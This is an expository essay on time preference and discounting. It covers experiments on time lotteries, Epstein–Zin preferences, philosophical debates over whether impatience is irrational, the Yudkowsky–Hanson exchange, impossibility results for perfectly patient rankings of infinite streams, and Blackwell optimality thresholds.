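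People don't seem to have the predicted taste for uncertain dates. *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost all the subjects in its experiment violated the prediction. According to *Time Lotteries* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018), a working-paper version of the same study, 197 subjects each made five choices between ways of receiving the same sum, with real money at stake. The first question offered $15 in two weeks, or a 75% chance of getting it in one week and a 25% chance of getting it in five. The certain date was chosen by 65.7% of the subjects in the group with long delays and 56.0% in the group with short ones. Only 2.9% of the long-delay group and 9.9% of the short-delay group chose the riskier dates all five times.

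Those last two figures are weaker evidence than they look. Someone who answered the five questions by tossing a coin would choose the riskier date every time only about 3% of the time, and so would nearly always violate the prediction. Over all five questions, subjects chose the safer dates 60.6% of the time with long delays and 47.9% with short ones, which is close to an even split. Discounting also gave them very little reason to prefer the riskier dates. For someone who discounts at about 5% a year, the uncertain date in the first question is worth roughly two thousandths of a cent more than the certain one, so even a very slight dislike of uncertainty would outweigh the difference.

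The comparison between the two groups is harder to dismiss, because subjects chose the uncertain dates less often when the delays were longer, although discounting should make those dates more attractive. Subjects who disliked ordinary gambles over money also tended to prefer the safer dates, although the two preferences are unrelated in the standard model. Animals may be different, since DeJarnette and colleagues cite evidence that foraging animals tend to favour uncertain delays.

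### Adding a separate attitude to risk

DeJarnette and colleagues suggest a small repair. The standard model values a prize x at time t at δᵗu(x) and takes the average over the possible outcomes. They first apply a further increasing function φ to each outcome:

V = E[φ(δᵗu(x))]

Since φ is increasing, it never changes how the agent ranks two options without risk, so the agent stays exactly as patient. But φ can change the agent's attitude to uncertain dates. If φ is the logarithm, each step of delay subtracts the same amount, and the agent is indifferent between a certain date and an uncertain one with the same average. If φ is more sharply curved than the logarithm, the agent prefers the certain date. With φ(v) = −1/v, for example, our agent with δ = 0.9 values certain delivery of one unit at step 10 at −2.87 and the gamble between steps 1 and 19 at only −4.26.

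Under this repair, an impatient agent that dislikes risk enough will choose a gamble that pays the larger sum later over one that pays it sooner. This is awkward because most impatient people would presumably want the larger sum sooner, a preference that DeJarnette and colleagues call stochastic impatience. Suppose the first gamble is an even chance of $100 today or $20 tomorrow, and the second is an even chance of $20 today or $100 tomorrow. Stochastic impatience favors the first, but that gamble contains both the best outcome, $100 today, and the worst, $20 tomorrow. With δ = 0.9, utility equal to dollars and φ(v) = −1/v, the agent chooses the second.

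In this model, an agent can't have both properties. It is stochastically impatient exactly when it never prefers a certain date to an uncertain one with the same average. DeJarnette and colleagues prove that the conflict persists in a much broader class of models, including many with hyperbolic discounting and distorted probabilities. The 2020 version gives a way to avoid the conflict, but it requires relaxing independence, a standard axiom of expected utility, for gambles that pay at different dates. Under independence, mixing two gambles with the same third one doesn't change which of them the agent prefers.

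### Kreps–Porteus and Epstein–Zin preferences

A similar problem arises for an agent that consumes something at every step, because the curvature of its utility function usually determines both how much it dislikes unevenness over time and how much it dislikes risk. An agent that adds up the square roots of its units prefers ⟨50, 50⟩ to ⟨0, 101⟩, and the same curvature makes it prefer a certain 50 units to an even chance of 0 or 101. These two preferences need not go together, since someone might be happy to eat a lot one year and little the next and still hate gambling.

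Epstein and Zin (1989) separated the two attitudes, building on a 1978 model by Kreps and Porteus. The agent works backwards from the future in two stages. It first replaces the uncertain value V′ of its position at the next step with the certain amount M that it finds equally good, then combines M with its consumption c now:

M = (E[V′^(1−α)])^(1/(1−α))

V = ((1 − δ)c^ρ + δM^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/ψ

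Here δ measures patience, α measures aversion to risk, and ψ, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, measures how readily the agent accepts uneven consumption over time. Suppose the next step is equally likely to be worth 50 or 150. Then M is 100 if α = 0, 75 if α = 2 and about 54 if α = 10. Changing α does not affect how the agent trades consumption between dates when there is no risk. If α = 1/ψ, the model reduces to ordinary discounted expected utility.

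But any other value of α makes the agent care about when it finds things out, even if it can't use the information. Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014), in *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, illustrate this with a coin toss. Consumption is fixed at steps 0 and 1, and the coin determines whether it is high or low at every step from 2 on. The agent cares whether the coin is tossed at step 1 or step 2.

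Suppose consumption is 100 now and at step 1, and a fair coin toss sets it at either 50 or 150 from step 2 on, with δ = 0.9 and α = 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, let ψ be so large that ρ is 1 and the agent averages over time. If the toss comes at step 2, the agent at step 1 replaces the gamble with 75, so its position then is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 75 = 77.5, and its position now is worth 79.75. If the toss comes at step 1, the position at that step is worth either 55 or 145. The certain equivalent of this gamble is 79.75, so the agent's position now is worth about 81.8. The early toss is better because the agent evaluates the gamble together with the safe consumption at step 1, which makes the outcomes proportionally closer. The agent would give up about 2.5% of its consumption at every step to have the coin tossed early.

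Epstein and colleagues calculated this premium with the parameters that economists use to explain stock and bond prices. It is the share of all consumption, now and later, that someone would give up to have every future risk resolved next month. In a standard model where changes in economic growth last a long time, the premium was around 25 to 30%. It was 7 to 10% when growth in one period was independent of growth in the next. Information about income could help someone plan, but here the person learns only what she will consume and can't act on it. Relief from anxiety doesn't justify the premium either, because someone who wants to escape anxiety should mind a risk more the longer she has to live with it, and recursive preferences of this kind rule that out. It is hard to believe that people would give up a quarter of lifetime consumption to learn this early, but Epstein and colleagues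 knew of no experiment that measured how much they would give up, so their case rests on readers' sense of what is plausible.

Epstein–Zin preferences can also violate stochastic impatience, which is the preference for a gamble that pairs the larger gain with the earlier date. *Stochastic impatience and the separation of time and risk preferences* (Dillenberger, Gottlieb and Ortoleva, 2025) compares two gambles over permanent rises in consumption. The first offers an even chance of 20% more from today or 10% more from next year, and the second an even chance of 10% more from today or 20% more from next year. With parameters from several well-known papers, such as risk aversion α = 10 and elasticity of intertemporal substitution ψ = 1.5, the agent chooses the second. Dillenberger and colleagues prove that when α is above 1, Epstein–Zin preferences satisfy stochastic impatience only if α is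 no greater than 1/ψ. Every application they know of assumes that α is greater than 1/ψ, usually because data on asset prices seem to require it.

Hansen and Sargent's alternative model separates patience from attitude to risk by penalising spread in the total utility still to come. It satisfies stochastic impatience only if the gap between the best and worst possible utility at a single step is small enough. The largest permitted gap shrinks as δ rises, and at δ = 0.99 it is less than a tenth of its size at δ = 0.9. This is because a patient agent gains little from getting the larger benefit sooner, so even a mild aversion to risk can outweigh that gain.

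## Is impatience irrational?

Few people object to discounting for risk, growing wealth or the chance to invest. But according to the philosopher Toby Ord, philosophers almost uniformly reject pure time preference because they see any bias towards the present as unfair. Someone who spends her own pension early isn't being unfair to anyone else, so we need a different argument to call her irrational.

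### The argument for temporal neutrality

Philosophers who think she is irrational usually argue roughly as follows.

1. When a benefit comes is not in itself a reason to care less about it.
2. A rational agent's preferences follow its reasons.
3. So an agent that cares less about a benefit only because it comes later is irrational.

Henry Sidgwick gave the classic statement of the view that impatience is irrational in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He held that a difference in time alone is no reasonable ground for caring more about one moment of experience than another, though a person may reasonably prefer a nearer good because it is more certain. John Rawls agreed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), arguing that a rational person sees her life as a whole and plans it so that she need never blame herself later, however things turn out.

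Meghan Sullivan, in *Time Biases* (2018), gives two arguments that impatience is irrational. The first starts from the principle that a prudent person wants her life from now on to go as well as possible. Someone who takes 10 units of utility today over 15 next year prefers a future with less utility, so she violates this principle. The second is that rational preferences don't respond to arbitrary differences, and Sullivan thinks distance from the present is arbitrary. She applies the second argument to the past too. Many people would rather have had a long, painful operation yesterday than face a short one tomorrow, and she thinks this preference is also a mistake.

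Neutrality in this sense is slightly weaker than perfect patience. Someone might prefer a life that gets better to one that gets worse, even if both contain the same utilities. She prefers ⟨1, 3, 4⟩ to ⟨4, 3, 1⟩, so she isn't perfectly patient. But she cares about the order of events, not how far they are from now, so she can accept that timing alone is no reason to care less about an event.

### Hume's objection

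David Hume denied that such preferences can be irrational. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "my own acknowledg'd lesser good to my greater". On the Humean view, an agent's reasons depend on what it wants. If an agent with δ = 0.5 knows all the facts and takes 6 units now over 10 at the next step, it has made no mistake, because it cares about timing and that gives it a reason to take the 6.

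Derek Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with the case of a man who cares about pain normally, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, though he knows the agony will hurt just as much. He has no false beliefs, yet he seems irrational. Sharon Street defended the Humean view in 2009, arguing that if we describe such a person in enough detail to make him believable, he looks very strange but not irrational. Even if Parfit is right about Tuesdays, ordinary impatience may not be irrational, because it is much less bizarre to care gradually less about more distant pain than to disregard pain on one day of the week.

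Parfit also raised a problem, which Sidgwick had already noticed, for people who are neutral about time but not about persons. If an egoist can ask why she should give up her own happiness for someone else's, she can also ask why she should give up pleasure now for pleasure later. A prudent egoist has to explain why the fact that a pleasure is hers is a reason to favour it, but the fact that it is happening now is not. Someone who is impartial between people as well as times avoids the problem.

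### Weaker connections to a later self

Parfit thought it could be rational for a person to care less about her distant future. He distinguished two relations between a person now and the same person later. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, acting on an old intention or keeping a character trait. It comes in degrees and usually weakens over the years. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections, so it can link a woman of eighty to the girl she was at ten, even if they have almost nothing in common. Parfit held that both relations give us reasons for special concern about our future, so when connectedness is weaker, one of these reasons is weaker.

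Suppose someone's concern for her future self is proportional to her connectedness to that self, and half of the links to her present self will be gone in twenty years. She needs two units of utility in twenty years for each unit she gives up now, which is a discount rate of about 3.4% a year. Over a day, the rate is only about 0.01%. Connectedness might therefore justify saving less for old age, but it can't justify taking 10 units today over 15 tomorrow. The rate needn't be constant, since a religious conversion might break more links in a month than the next ten years do.

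Someone who believes in temporal neutrality can accept that a person may care less about a barely connected later self, because the reason for caring less isn't time itself. But then she can't use neutrality to show that everyone ought to save for old age. David Brink defends the case for saving by arguing that a person who makes a sacrifice for her own later benefit is automatically compensated, since the same person loses and gains. This works if being the same person is enough. If Parfit is right that connectedness also matters, a benefit to a barely connected later self is poor compensation.

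Parfit still thought gross imprudence deserved criticism. He describes a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares that it may cause him great suffering fifty years later. Parfit suggests that we criticise the boy on moral grounds, much as we would if he risked causing that suffering to someone else.

### Consistency doesn't fix the discount factor

An agent with a constant discount factor never reverses its plans, so nobody can exploit it by trading on reversals. This removes one argument that impatience is incoherent, and therefore irrational regardless of what counts as a reason. A patient trader can still profit from the agent's impatience. Suppose an agent with δ = 0.9 expects 50 units at each of eleven steps. At each of the first ten, the trader offers it 10 units in exchange for 11 at the next step. The agent always accepts, because it values the later 11 at 9.9. It ends up with 60 units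 at the first step, 49 at each of the next nine and 39 at the last, for a total of 540 instead of 550.

The trader has gained 10 units, but the agent also expected to gain. At the start, it valued the whole series of trades at about 0.65 units, and at each later step it still wanted to make the next trade. The hyperbolic agent that swapped its claim and then swapped it back was worse off however we weighted the days. The agent with δ = 0.9 is worse off only if we weight every step equally, and someone who thinks impatience is rational has no reason to do that.

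Consistency even allows an agent to ignore Tuesdays. If it gives them zero weight both in advance and on the day, its weights satisfy Lattimore and Hutter's condition and it never reverses a plan. (Parfit's man is different, because he starts to mind the pain when Tuesday arrives.)

Neutrality therefore needs a further requirement, that moving a benefit to another time does not by itself make it matter less. Adding this as an axiom would come close to assuming the conclusion, and for endless trajectories it would conflict with Koopmans's axioms, which require δ to be below 1. The requirement has to be supported by arguing that a benefit's timing is not a reason to value it less, which is a claim about what matters and not about coherence.

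In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* (2021), Craig Callender doubts there is a good defence even of the rule that discounting should be exponential. He builds what he considers the best case for it by combining an assumption that discounting shouldn't be arbitrary with an argument that agents who discount in other ways make choices that leave them worse off. He finds this case deeply flawed and concludes that non-exponential discounting is often rational and may even be required.

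The usual charges of irrationality don't apply to some non-exponential discounters, such as an agent that foresees its preference reversals or one that is unsure of its risk of dying. A defender of the exponential rule can reply that foresight may lead the first agent to settle for a smaller prize, and that the second agent isn't showing pure time preference.

The appeal to non-arbitrariness is harder to defend, because it seems to rule out constant discounting too. If it is arbitrary to treat the wait from day 30 to day 31 differently from the wait from today to tomorrow, it may be just as arbitrary to care less about day 31 than about day 30. That would lead to δ = 1, as Sullivan would want, so someone who thinks distance in time can matter needs another argument for why it must matter at a constant rate.

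### Other people's futures

In his 1928 work on national saving, Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weakness of the imagination. This claim concerns what a nation owes its later members, so it doesn't show that someone who discounts her own pleasures is irrational. Ramsey's own attitude was more relaxed, and in 1925 he told a Cambridge discussion society that the eventual death of everything had a present value of "almost nothing" at compound discount. Rawls asked people to agree on a saving rate without knowing which generation they belonged to, so nobody could favour her own.

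A common defence of discounting is that later generations will be richer. Cowen (2007), in *Caring about the Distant Future*, replies that if rich people gain less from extra wealth, we can give their gains less weight directly, without discounting for time as well. If a later generation were poorer than ours, a discount for time would still reduce the weight of its gains, while Cowen's method would increase it.

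Partiality is a better defence. Most people think parents may favour their own children over strangers, and Andreas Mogensen has argued that a community may similarly owe more to its nearer descendants. As with connectedness, the reason for discounting is a relationship that happens to weaken over time. This might justify a discount for each generation, but it doesn't give a parent a reason to prefer that her daughter benefit this year rather than next.

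Sung (2023) argues in *Time Bias and Altruism* that because we discount the future, we morally ought to care more about other people's present well-being than about our own well-being in the distant future. Suppose someone gives a stranger's well-being a twentieth of the weight of her own and discounts by 5% a year. The stranger's well-being today then counts for more than her own well-being 59 years from now. Sung concludes that we ought to sacrifice some of our distant well-being to relieve other people's suffering now, for example by giving to charity.

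Governments need a discount rate whether or not philosophers agree on one. *Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021) reviews the two main approaches, which base the rate on either market prices or ethical principles. A market rate reflects any impatience savers and borrowers have, so someone who thinks impatience towards future people is unfair has a reason to prefer the ethical approach.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

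In January 2008, two writers on the blog *Overcoming Bias* argued about whether anyone should discount the future, and whether designers should build discounting into artificial agents. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Against Discount Rates*, accepted discounting for inflation, for other investments and for the risk of catastrophe. He objected to treating a poor family's access to clean water in 2008 as 5% more important than a similar family's access in 2009, and compared this to racial discrimination. Compounded over a century, a 5% rate would justify saving one person from torture today even if 168 people were tortured later as a result.

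He also criticised designers who give an artificial agent a planning horizon of a thousand years to simplify the mathematics. He wrote that such an agent would happily let the galaxy explode in year 1,001. A commenter replied that an agent that wants what humans want would prevent this, because people alive in year 1,000 wouldn't want to live in a galaxy that was about to explode. This helps only if the agent gives weight to those people's wishes about what happens after its horizon, and to that extent it no longer ignores that time.

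Yudkowsky also applied discounting to the past. At 5% a year, a person in 1600 counts for as much as about 1.2 billion people in 2008. He concluded that if you wouldn't burn that many people alive to save the philosopher Giordano Bruno from the stake, you don't have a 5% discount rate. But this assumes that the weights keep rising as we go back in time. A discounter could instead give less weight to times further from the present in either direction, and Bruno would then count for almost nothing. Either weighting can be consistent, because consistency constrains only the weights on future dates.

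However, a person who discounts the past as well as the future has a harder time defending her impatience. At twenty she gives her twentieth year more weight than her fortieth, but by forty she has reversed that ranking. The economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy argued in 2004 that a planner who takes these later points of view into account should be more patient than the person is at the start.

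Carl Shulman made an argument that Yudkowsky thought was new: an artificial agent with a 5% discount rate would have a nearly infinite incentive to spend all its resources on attempting time travel, because benefits in the distant past would count so heavily. This again assumes that the weights keep rising into the past. Commenters pointed out that an agent with no pure time preference could have the same incentive if it could invest resources in the past and let them grow. Such an agent might also spend everything on a tiny chance of escaping the universe before the universe runs down. Patience therefore doesn't keep an agent from pursuing huge prizes at tiny odds.

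Robin Hanson, an economist and the blog's other main writer, saw a conflict of interests. In the comments, he said we don't need a time machine to see how little we care about our ancestors. Many of them wanted us to remember and revere them, and we mostly don't, though we could. He proposed deals across time, in which we invest for future people and they agree to remember us. This is close to the Humean view, since people at different times want different things and have to bargain.

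Hanson also argued that people's behaviour shows they don't care about the distant future. *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach*, a post from about five years later, quotes his calculation. At a 2% annual return, money grows about 10¹⁰³-fold in 12,000 years, so even if there is only a one in a thousand chance that future people receive it, the average return is still about 10¹⁰⁰-fold. He asked how anyone who isn't eager to invest on these terms can claim to care about those people at all.

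One commenter objected that a fund is at risk every year, but a 1% annual chance of losing everything doesn't defeat the argument. The fund would have only a 4 × 10⁻⁵³ chance of lasting 12,000 years, yet average wealth would still grow by almost 1% a year, or more than 10⁵⁰-fold over the whole period. Average wealth shrinks only if the annual risk exceeds about 1.96%. The essayist Gwern cited an estimate that 99% of organisations fail within a century, which implies an annual risk of about 4.5%. He also described the estate of Wellington R. Burt, which lost about 75% of its real value over almost a century in the United States without any scandal or expropriation.

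Another commenter defended Hanson by pointing to uncertainty about the risk that a fund fails, as Weitzman did for discount rates. If there is even a small chance, Hanson's one in a thousand, of a legal order under which funds almost never fail, that possibility dominates the average. Philip Trammell made a related point about Gwern's main historical example, the perpetual charities of the Islamic world. If many of them failed for the same reasons, a new one could still face a fairly low annual risk, despite the lack of survivors.

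A more serious weakness of the calculation is that it counts money, not utility. If a $1,000 fund grows at the same rate as an $80 trillion world economy, it remains one part in 80 billion of the total. Its beneficiaries might be so rich by then that the money would hardly help them, and a 10¹⁰⁰-fold rise in real output may be physically impossible. Someone with no pure time preference could therefore turn down Hanson's investment and spend the money on reducing the risk of catastrophe instead. Her refusal wouldn't show that she is impatient, just as taking $100 today over $105 in a year doesn't.

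Hanson's argument is harder to dismiss over a single lifetime. *Investment and Inefficient Charity* (2013) reports that he told a room of people to invest their donations and give the money away just before they die, because investment returns have exceeded economic growth for 3,000 years. It calls some of his points "genuinely unsettling". In *If More Now, Less Later*, Hanson says you can do more good by saving now and giving later if you care equally about later people, they will need help just as much, and interest rates are positive. A donor who accepts this and waits a year will have more money to give, but will face the same argument again.

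## Perfect patience when the future has no end

Someone who thinks impatience is irrational wants every future time to count equally. If the future never ends, it is hard to say what an agent with this attitude should prefer. It can't just add up its utilities, because one unit at every step and two units at every step both add up to infinity. Defining perfect patience as indifference to the order in which utilities arrive can also contradict preferring more utility to less.

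### Reordering an endless list

Suppose an agent gets utilities ⟨1, 0, 1, 0, …⟩, alternating forever. Raising the utility at the second step from 0 to 1 gives ⟨1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …⟩. This trajectory is better at one step and worse at none, so an agent that wants more utility prefers it. But the two trajectories are rearrangements of each other. Both contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so we can pair the first 1 in one with the first 1 in the other, the second with the second, and so on, then do the same with the 0s. An agent that is indifferent between all reorderings must therefore consider the two equally good, which contradicts its preference for the second.

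The usual way to avoid this contradiction is to require indifference only to finite permutations, which move finitely many entries and leave the rest in place. After the last entry it moves, a finite permutation can't change how many 1s the agent has received so far. At every step from the second onwards, the agent has received one more 1 on the improved trajectory than on the original, so no finite permutation turns one into the other. Zame (2007) uses this weaker condition to model a perfectly patient agent in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*.

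Most of the literature treats the entries as the welfare of successive generations and calls the condition anonymity or intergenerational equity. According to *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020), Peter Diamond formalised it in 1965 as indifference to swapping the utilities of any two generations. For transitive preferences, this is equivalent to indifference to any finite permutation, because a series of swaps can produce any such permutation.

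The difficulties come from combining anonymity with a preference for more. Under the strong Pareto condition, the agent prefers one trajectory to another if it is better at some step and worse at none. The weak Pareto condition requires this preference only if the trajectory is better at every step.

### No continuous ranking and no utility function

In *The evaluation of infinite utility streams*, Diamond (1965) proved that no complete and transitive ranking can satisfy anonymity, respect the Pareto ordering and be continuous in the supremum norm. This norm measures the distance between two trajectories as the largest gap between them at any step. Continuity requires that if a sequence of trajectories, each at least as good as x, gets closer and closer to y, then y is at least as good as x.

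An example shows the conflict with strong Pareto. Let y begin with 0 and then contain every fraction between 0 and 1 once, in some order. Let x be the same list with the first entry changed to 1. Now raise the first entry of y from 0 to 0.1, the entry 0.1 to 0.2, and so on until 0.9 becomes 1. No entry has risen by more than 0.1, but the new list is a finite permutation of x, because the ten changed places now contain 0.1, 0.2, …, 1, and the same places in x contain 1, 0.1, …, 0.9. The agent must therefore consider the new list exactly as good as x. Smaller increments, such as 0.01 or 0.001, give lists as close to y as we like, all exactly as good as x. By continuity y is at least as good as x, but strong Pareto requires x to be better.

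Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating infinite utility streams with intergenerational equity*, showed that no assignment of real numbers to trajectories, continuous or not, can represent a ranking that satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto. This is true even if the only possible utilities at each time are 0 and 1.

To see why, list all the fractions between 0 and 1, one for each step. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) have a 1 at every step whose fraction is below r, and a 0 elsewhere. Changing one of the 0s to a 1 makes the trajectory better, so a utility function would leave a gap between the values of x(r) and the improved version. If s is greater than r, x(s) has a 1 everywhere x(r) does and at infinitely many other steps. At most one swap, which doesn't change the value, moves the extra 1 in the improved x(r) to a step where x(s) also has a 1. Since x(s) still has more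 1s, it is worth more than the improved x(r), so the gaps for different numbers never overlap. Each gap would then contain a different fraction, but there are far more real numbers than fractions, so the gaps can't all fit on the number line.

The strong Pareto condition matters here. If utilities can only be 0 or 1, weak Pareto only requires the agent to prefer 1 at every step to 0 at every step, and a function that values each trajectory by its worst step meets this requirement. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) examines which Pareto conditions between these two in strength allow a utility function.

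### Rankings that nobody can write down

Svensson proved in 1980 that there are complete and transitive rankings that satisfy anonymity and strong Pareto. His proof starts with an incomplete ranking, in which x is better than y if some finite permutation of x is better than y at some step and worse at none. This leaves many pairs unranked, but a lemma by Szpilrajn shows that we can rank them all without creating a contradiction. The proof of the lemma depends on the Axiom of Choice, which lets mathematicians pick one element from each set in any collection of non-empty sets without giving a rule for picking. So Svensson's proof shows that a complete ranking exists but doesn't specify how it ranks any of the pairs that the incomplete ranking left unranked.

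Zame proved that when utility at each step can be anything from 0 to 1, no complete and transitive ranking that satisfies anonymity and weak Pareto is measurable. This means that if we draw two trajectories at random, there is no well-defined probability that the agent finds the first at least as good as the second.

Suppose the ranking were measurable, and that two trajectories had all their utilities drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. Finite permutations don't affect the ranking, so the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law implies that the agent prefers the first trajectory with probability 0 or 1. The probability can't be 1, because by symmetry the agent is just as likely to prefer the second. The agent is therefore indifferent between almost all pairs, so there is a trajectory x that it considers exactly as good as almost every other. We can now choose a set of trajectories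 with probability above one half and raise every utility in them by an amount that depends only on the step, keeping all utilities below 1. This shift doesn't change the set's probability. Almost every trajectory in the set was as good as x, so by weak Pareto almost every raised one is better than x. More than half of all trajectories are then better than x, which contradicts almost all of them being exactly as good.

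From this, Zame derives that we can neither prove nor disprove that such a ranking exists using the axioms on which nearly all of economics and classical analysis rely. These are the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms of set theory and the Axiom of Dependent Choice, which allows an endless series of choices where each depends on the ones before. Even with the full Axiom of Choice, we cannot give an explicit description and prove that it defines such a ranking.

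Lauwers reached a similar result with a different argument in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (2010). A collection of infinite sets of whole numbers is Ramsey if there is an infinite set whose infinite subsets are either all in the collection or all outside it. Every collection that mathematicians can ordinarily describe has this property, but a complete ranking of the kind we want would yield one that doesn't. Zame notes that Lauwers's original 2006 argument applied to a narrower range of trajectories.

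Zame wrongly claimed that any strict preference satisfying anonymity leaves almost all pairs of trajectories without a strict ranking. Greinecker and Nielsen give a counterexample in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?: Correction*. They modify Svensson's construction so that the agent is indifferent only between finite permutations, which means almost every pair has a strict ranking. Zame had assumed that if two sets each contain no measurable part of positive size, their union doesn't either. This is true when the two sets are measurable, and his other theorems need only that case, so they still stand.

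A perfectly patient agent can therefore be decisive in principle, but nobody can say what it would decide. A utility function wouldn't necessarily help. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026), which studies other fairness conditions, points out that such a function may itself depend on the Axiom of Choice.

### Averages, overtaking and discount factors near 1

In practice, people who want a patient agent use an explicit rule and accept that it leaves some pairs unranked. Zame lists the main rules. Under the long-run average rule, an agent prefers x to y if x's average lead per step eventually stays above some positive number. Under the overtaking rule, x's total lead must eventually stay above some positive number. Under another rule, the agent prefers x if x has the larger discounted sum for every δ close enough to 1, which is the idea behind Blackwell optimality.

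Suppose stream A gives 10 units of utility at the first step and 1 unit at every later step, forever, while stream B gives nothing at the first step and 1.1 units at every later step. With a constant discount factor δ, B's later advantage is worth 0.1 × δ/(1 − δ), which exceeds A's initial 10 units only if δ is above 100/101, or about 0.9901. An agent with δ = 0.99 values that advantage at 9.9 and chooses A, while an agent with δ = 0.991 values it at about 11 and chooses B.

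An agent that uses overtaking keeps a running total of B's lead over A. This total starts at −10 and rises by 0.1 per step, reaching zero after 101 steps, when each stream has paid 110 units. After that B's lead grows without limit, so the agent takes B. An agent that uses the long-run average also takes B, because the average payment per step tends to 1 under A and 1.1 under B. So does an agent that uses Blackwell optimality, because B is better at every δ between 100/101 and 1.

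The size of the first payment makes no difference to these three agents. If A began with a million units, B would need ten million further steps to catch up, and a discounting agent would choose B only if its δ were above 10,000,000/10,000,001. But the long-run averages would still be 1 and 1.1.

The rules disagree once the later payments are equal. Suppose B also pays 1 per step after its first step. A's lead is then always 10, so an agent that uses overtaking chooses A. An agent that uses Blackwell optimality does too, because A is worth 10 more at every δ. But an agent that uses the long-run average has no preference, because the average difference is only 0.01 per step after a thousand steps and keeps shrinking towards zero. It would give up the 10 units for any permanent gain per step, however small.

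| Rule | 10 then 1s, or 0 then 1.1s | 10 then 1s, or 0 then 1s | ⟨1, 0, 0, …⟩ or ⟨0, 1, 0, …⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting, δ = 0.99 | first | first | first |
| Long-run average | second | no preference | no preference |
| Overtaking | second | first | no preference |
| Blackwell optimality | second | first | first |

The last column shows that Blackwell optimality isn't quite perfect patience. One unit now is worth more than one unit at the next step for every δ below 1, so the agent prefers the earlier unit. Zame includes this rule among his examples of preferences that ignore finite permutations, but the rule as he defines it doesn't ignore them. It would if we required the lead in discounted utility to stay above some positive number as δ approaches 1, because the lead from getting one unit a step earlier shrinks to zero.

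None of these rules can rank every pair of trajectories. For example, one trajectory has a 1 at the first step, 0s up to step 10, 1s up to step 100, 0s up to step 1,000, and so on, while another has 0.5 at every step. The first trajectory's average per step swings between about 0.09 and 0.91 forever, so its total and average keep moving above and below those of the second. Which trajectory has the higher discounted total also keeps changing as δ approaches 1.

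### Blackwell's theorem

Trajectories like that don't cause problems in a finite decision process, which has finitely many states and actions. A stationary policy always responds to the same state with the same action. Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite process has a stationary policy that is optimal for every δ close enough to 1. This policy also has the best possible long-run average.

Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, summarise the usual proof. The value of a stationary policy is one polynomial in δ divided by another. In our example, A is worth (10 − 9δ)/(1 − δ) and B is worth 1.1δ/(1 − δ). Two such expressions are either identical or equal at only finitely many values of δ, and there are only finitely many stationary policies to compare. The ranking of policies therefore changes for the last time at some δ below 1, and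 whichever policy is best just above that value stays best all the way to 1. The values of A and B cross only at δ = 100/101.

The proof requires a finite process. With infinitely many states, a prize might keep growing for as long as the agent waits, and then a higher δ can always make a longer wait optimal. The theorem also requires an agent that maximises expected reward. Pitera and Stettner consider one that values an uncertain total S at (1/a) ln E[e^(aS)], where a negative a means that the agent dislikes risk. Discounting shrinks the stakes at later steps, so the agent behaves as if it were less averse to risk there, and its best policy may change over time. There may be no single stationary policy that is optimal for every δ near 1. But for processes where every state can follow every other, they report a weaker result: for any given step, if δ is close enough to 1, the rule the agent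 uses at that step would give the best long-run risk-adjusted average if used forever.

In 1969, Veinott introduced a series of standards between the long-run average and Blackwell optimality. A policy meets the standard of order d if its lead over every rival in discounted value, divided by (1 − δ)ᵈ, has a lower limit of at least zero as δ approaches 1.

At d = −1, the lead is multiplied by 1 − δ, so a lead of 10 vanishes as δ approaches 1 and only permanent differences in reward per step count. This is the long-run average standard. At d = 0, a one-off lead of 10 also counts. At d = 1, getting the same unit one step sooner counts too, because that lead is proportional to 1 − δ. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it meets the standard at every d. An agent that applies only the first two standards is indifferent to reordering a finite number of rewards, while one that also applies later standards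 uses timing to break ties.

### How close to 1 is close enough

Blackwell's theorem suggests that one can find a patient policy simply by choosing a δ very close to 1 and solving the discounted problem. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) show in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that every finite process has a threshold, now called the Blackwell threshold, above which any policy that is optimal for the chosen δ is also Blackwell optimal. But the threshold depends on the problem, and the running time of standard methods grows in proportion to 1/(1 − δ), so a needlessly high δ wastes computing time.

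Without some restriction on the rewards, the threshold can be as close to 1 as we like. If B's later advantage is 0.001 per step instead of 0.1, for example, it rises from 100/101 to 10,000/10,001. Researchers therefore assume that rewards are whole numbers no larger than W in size and that all transition probabilities are multiples of 1/M. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, give the strongest bounds so far. They state them in terms of the interest rate ρ = (1 − δ)/δ, which falls to 0 as δ rises to 1. For a process with n states, the threshold value of ρ is at least

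1 / (4W × Mⁿ⁻¹ × C),

where C is the largest number of ways to choose a group of fixed size from n + 1 things. Any positive ρ below this is therefore small enough.

For streams A and B, multiplying all payments by ten gives whole numbers up to W = 100. There are three states, the start and one for each stream. Nothing is random, so M = 1, and C is 6. The bound is 1/2,400, so any δ above 2,400/2,401 is high enough. The true threshold, 100/101, is much lower, but finding it directly requires comparing the policies.

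Some pair of policies ties at the threshold, so the proof can treat the threshold value of ρ as a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. For A and B, this polynomial is 100ρ − 1. By a classical result of Cauchy's, if no coefficient of such a polynomial is larger than H in size, no positive root is smaller than 1/(2H). Earlier proofs compared all pairs of policies, which produces polynomials of degree up to about 2n with very large coefficients. Allamigeon and colleagues show that comparing policies that differ in only one state is enough, which reduces the degree to at most n − 1 and makes the coefficients much smaller.

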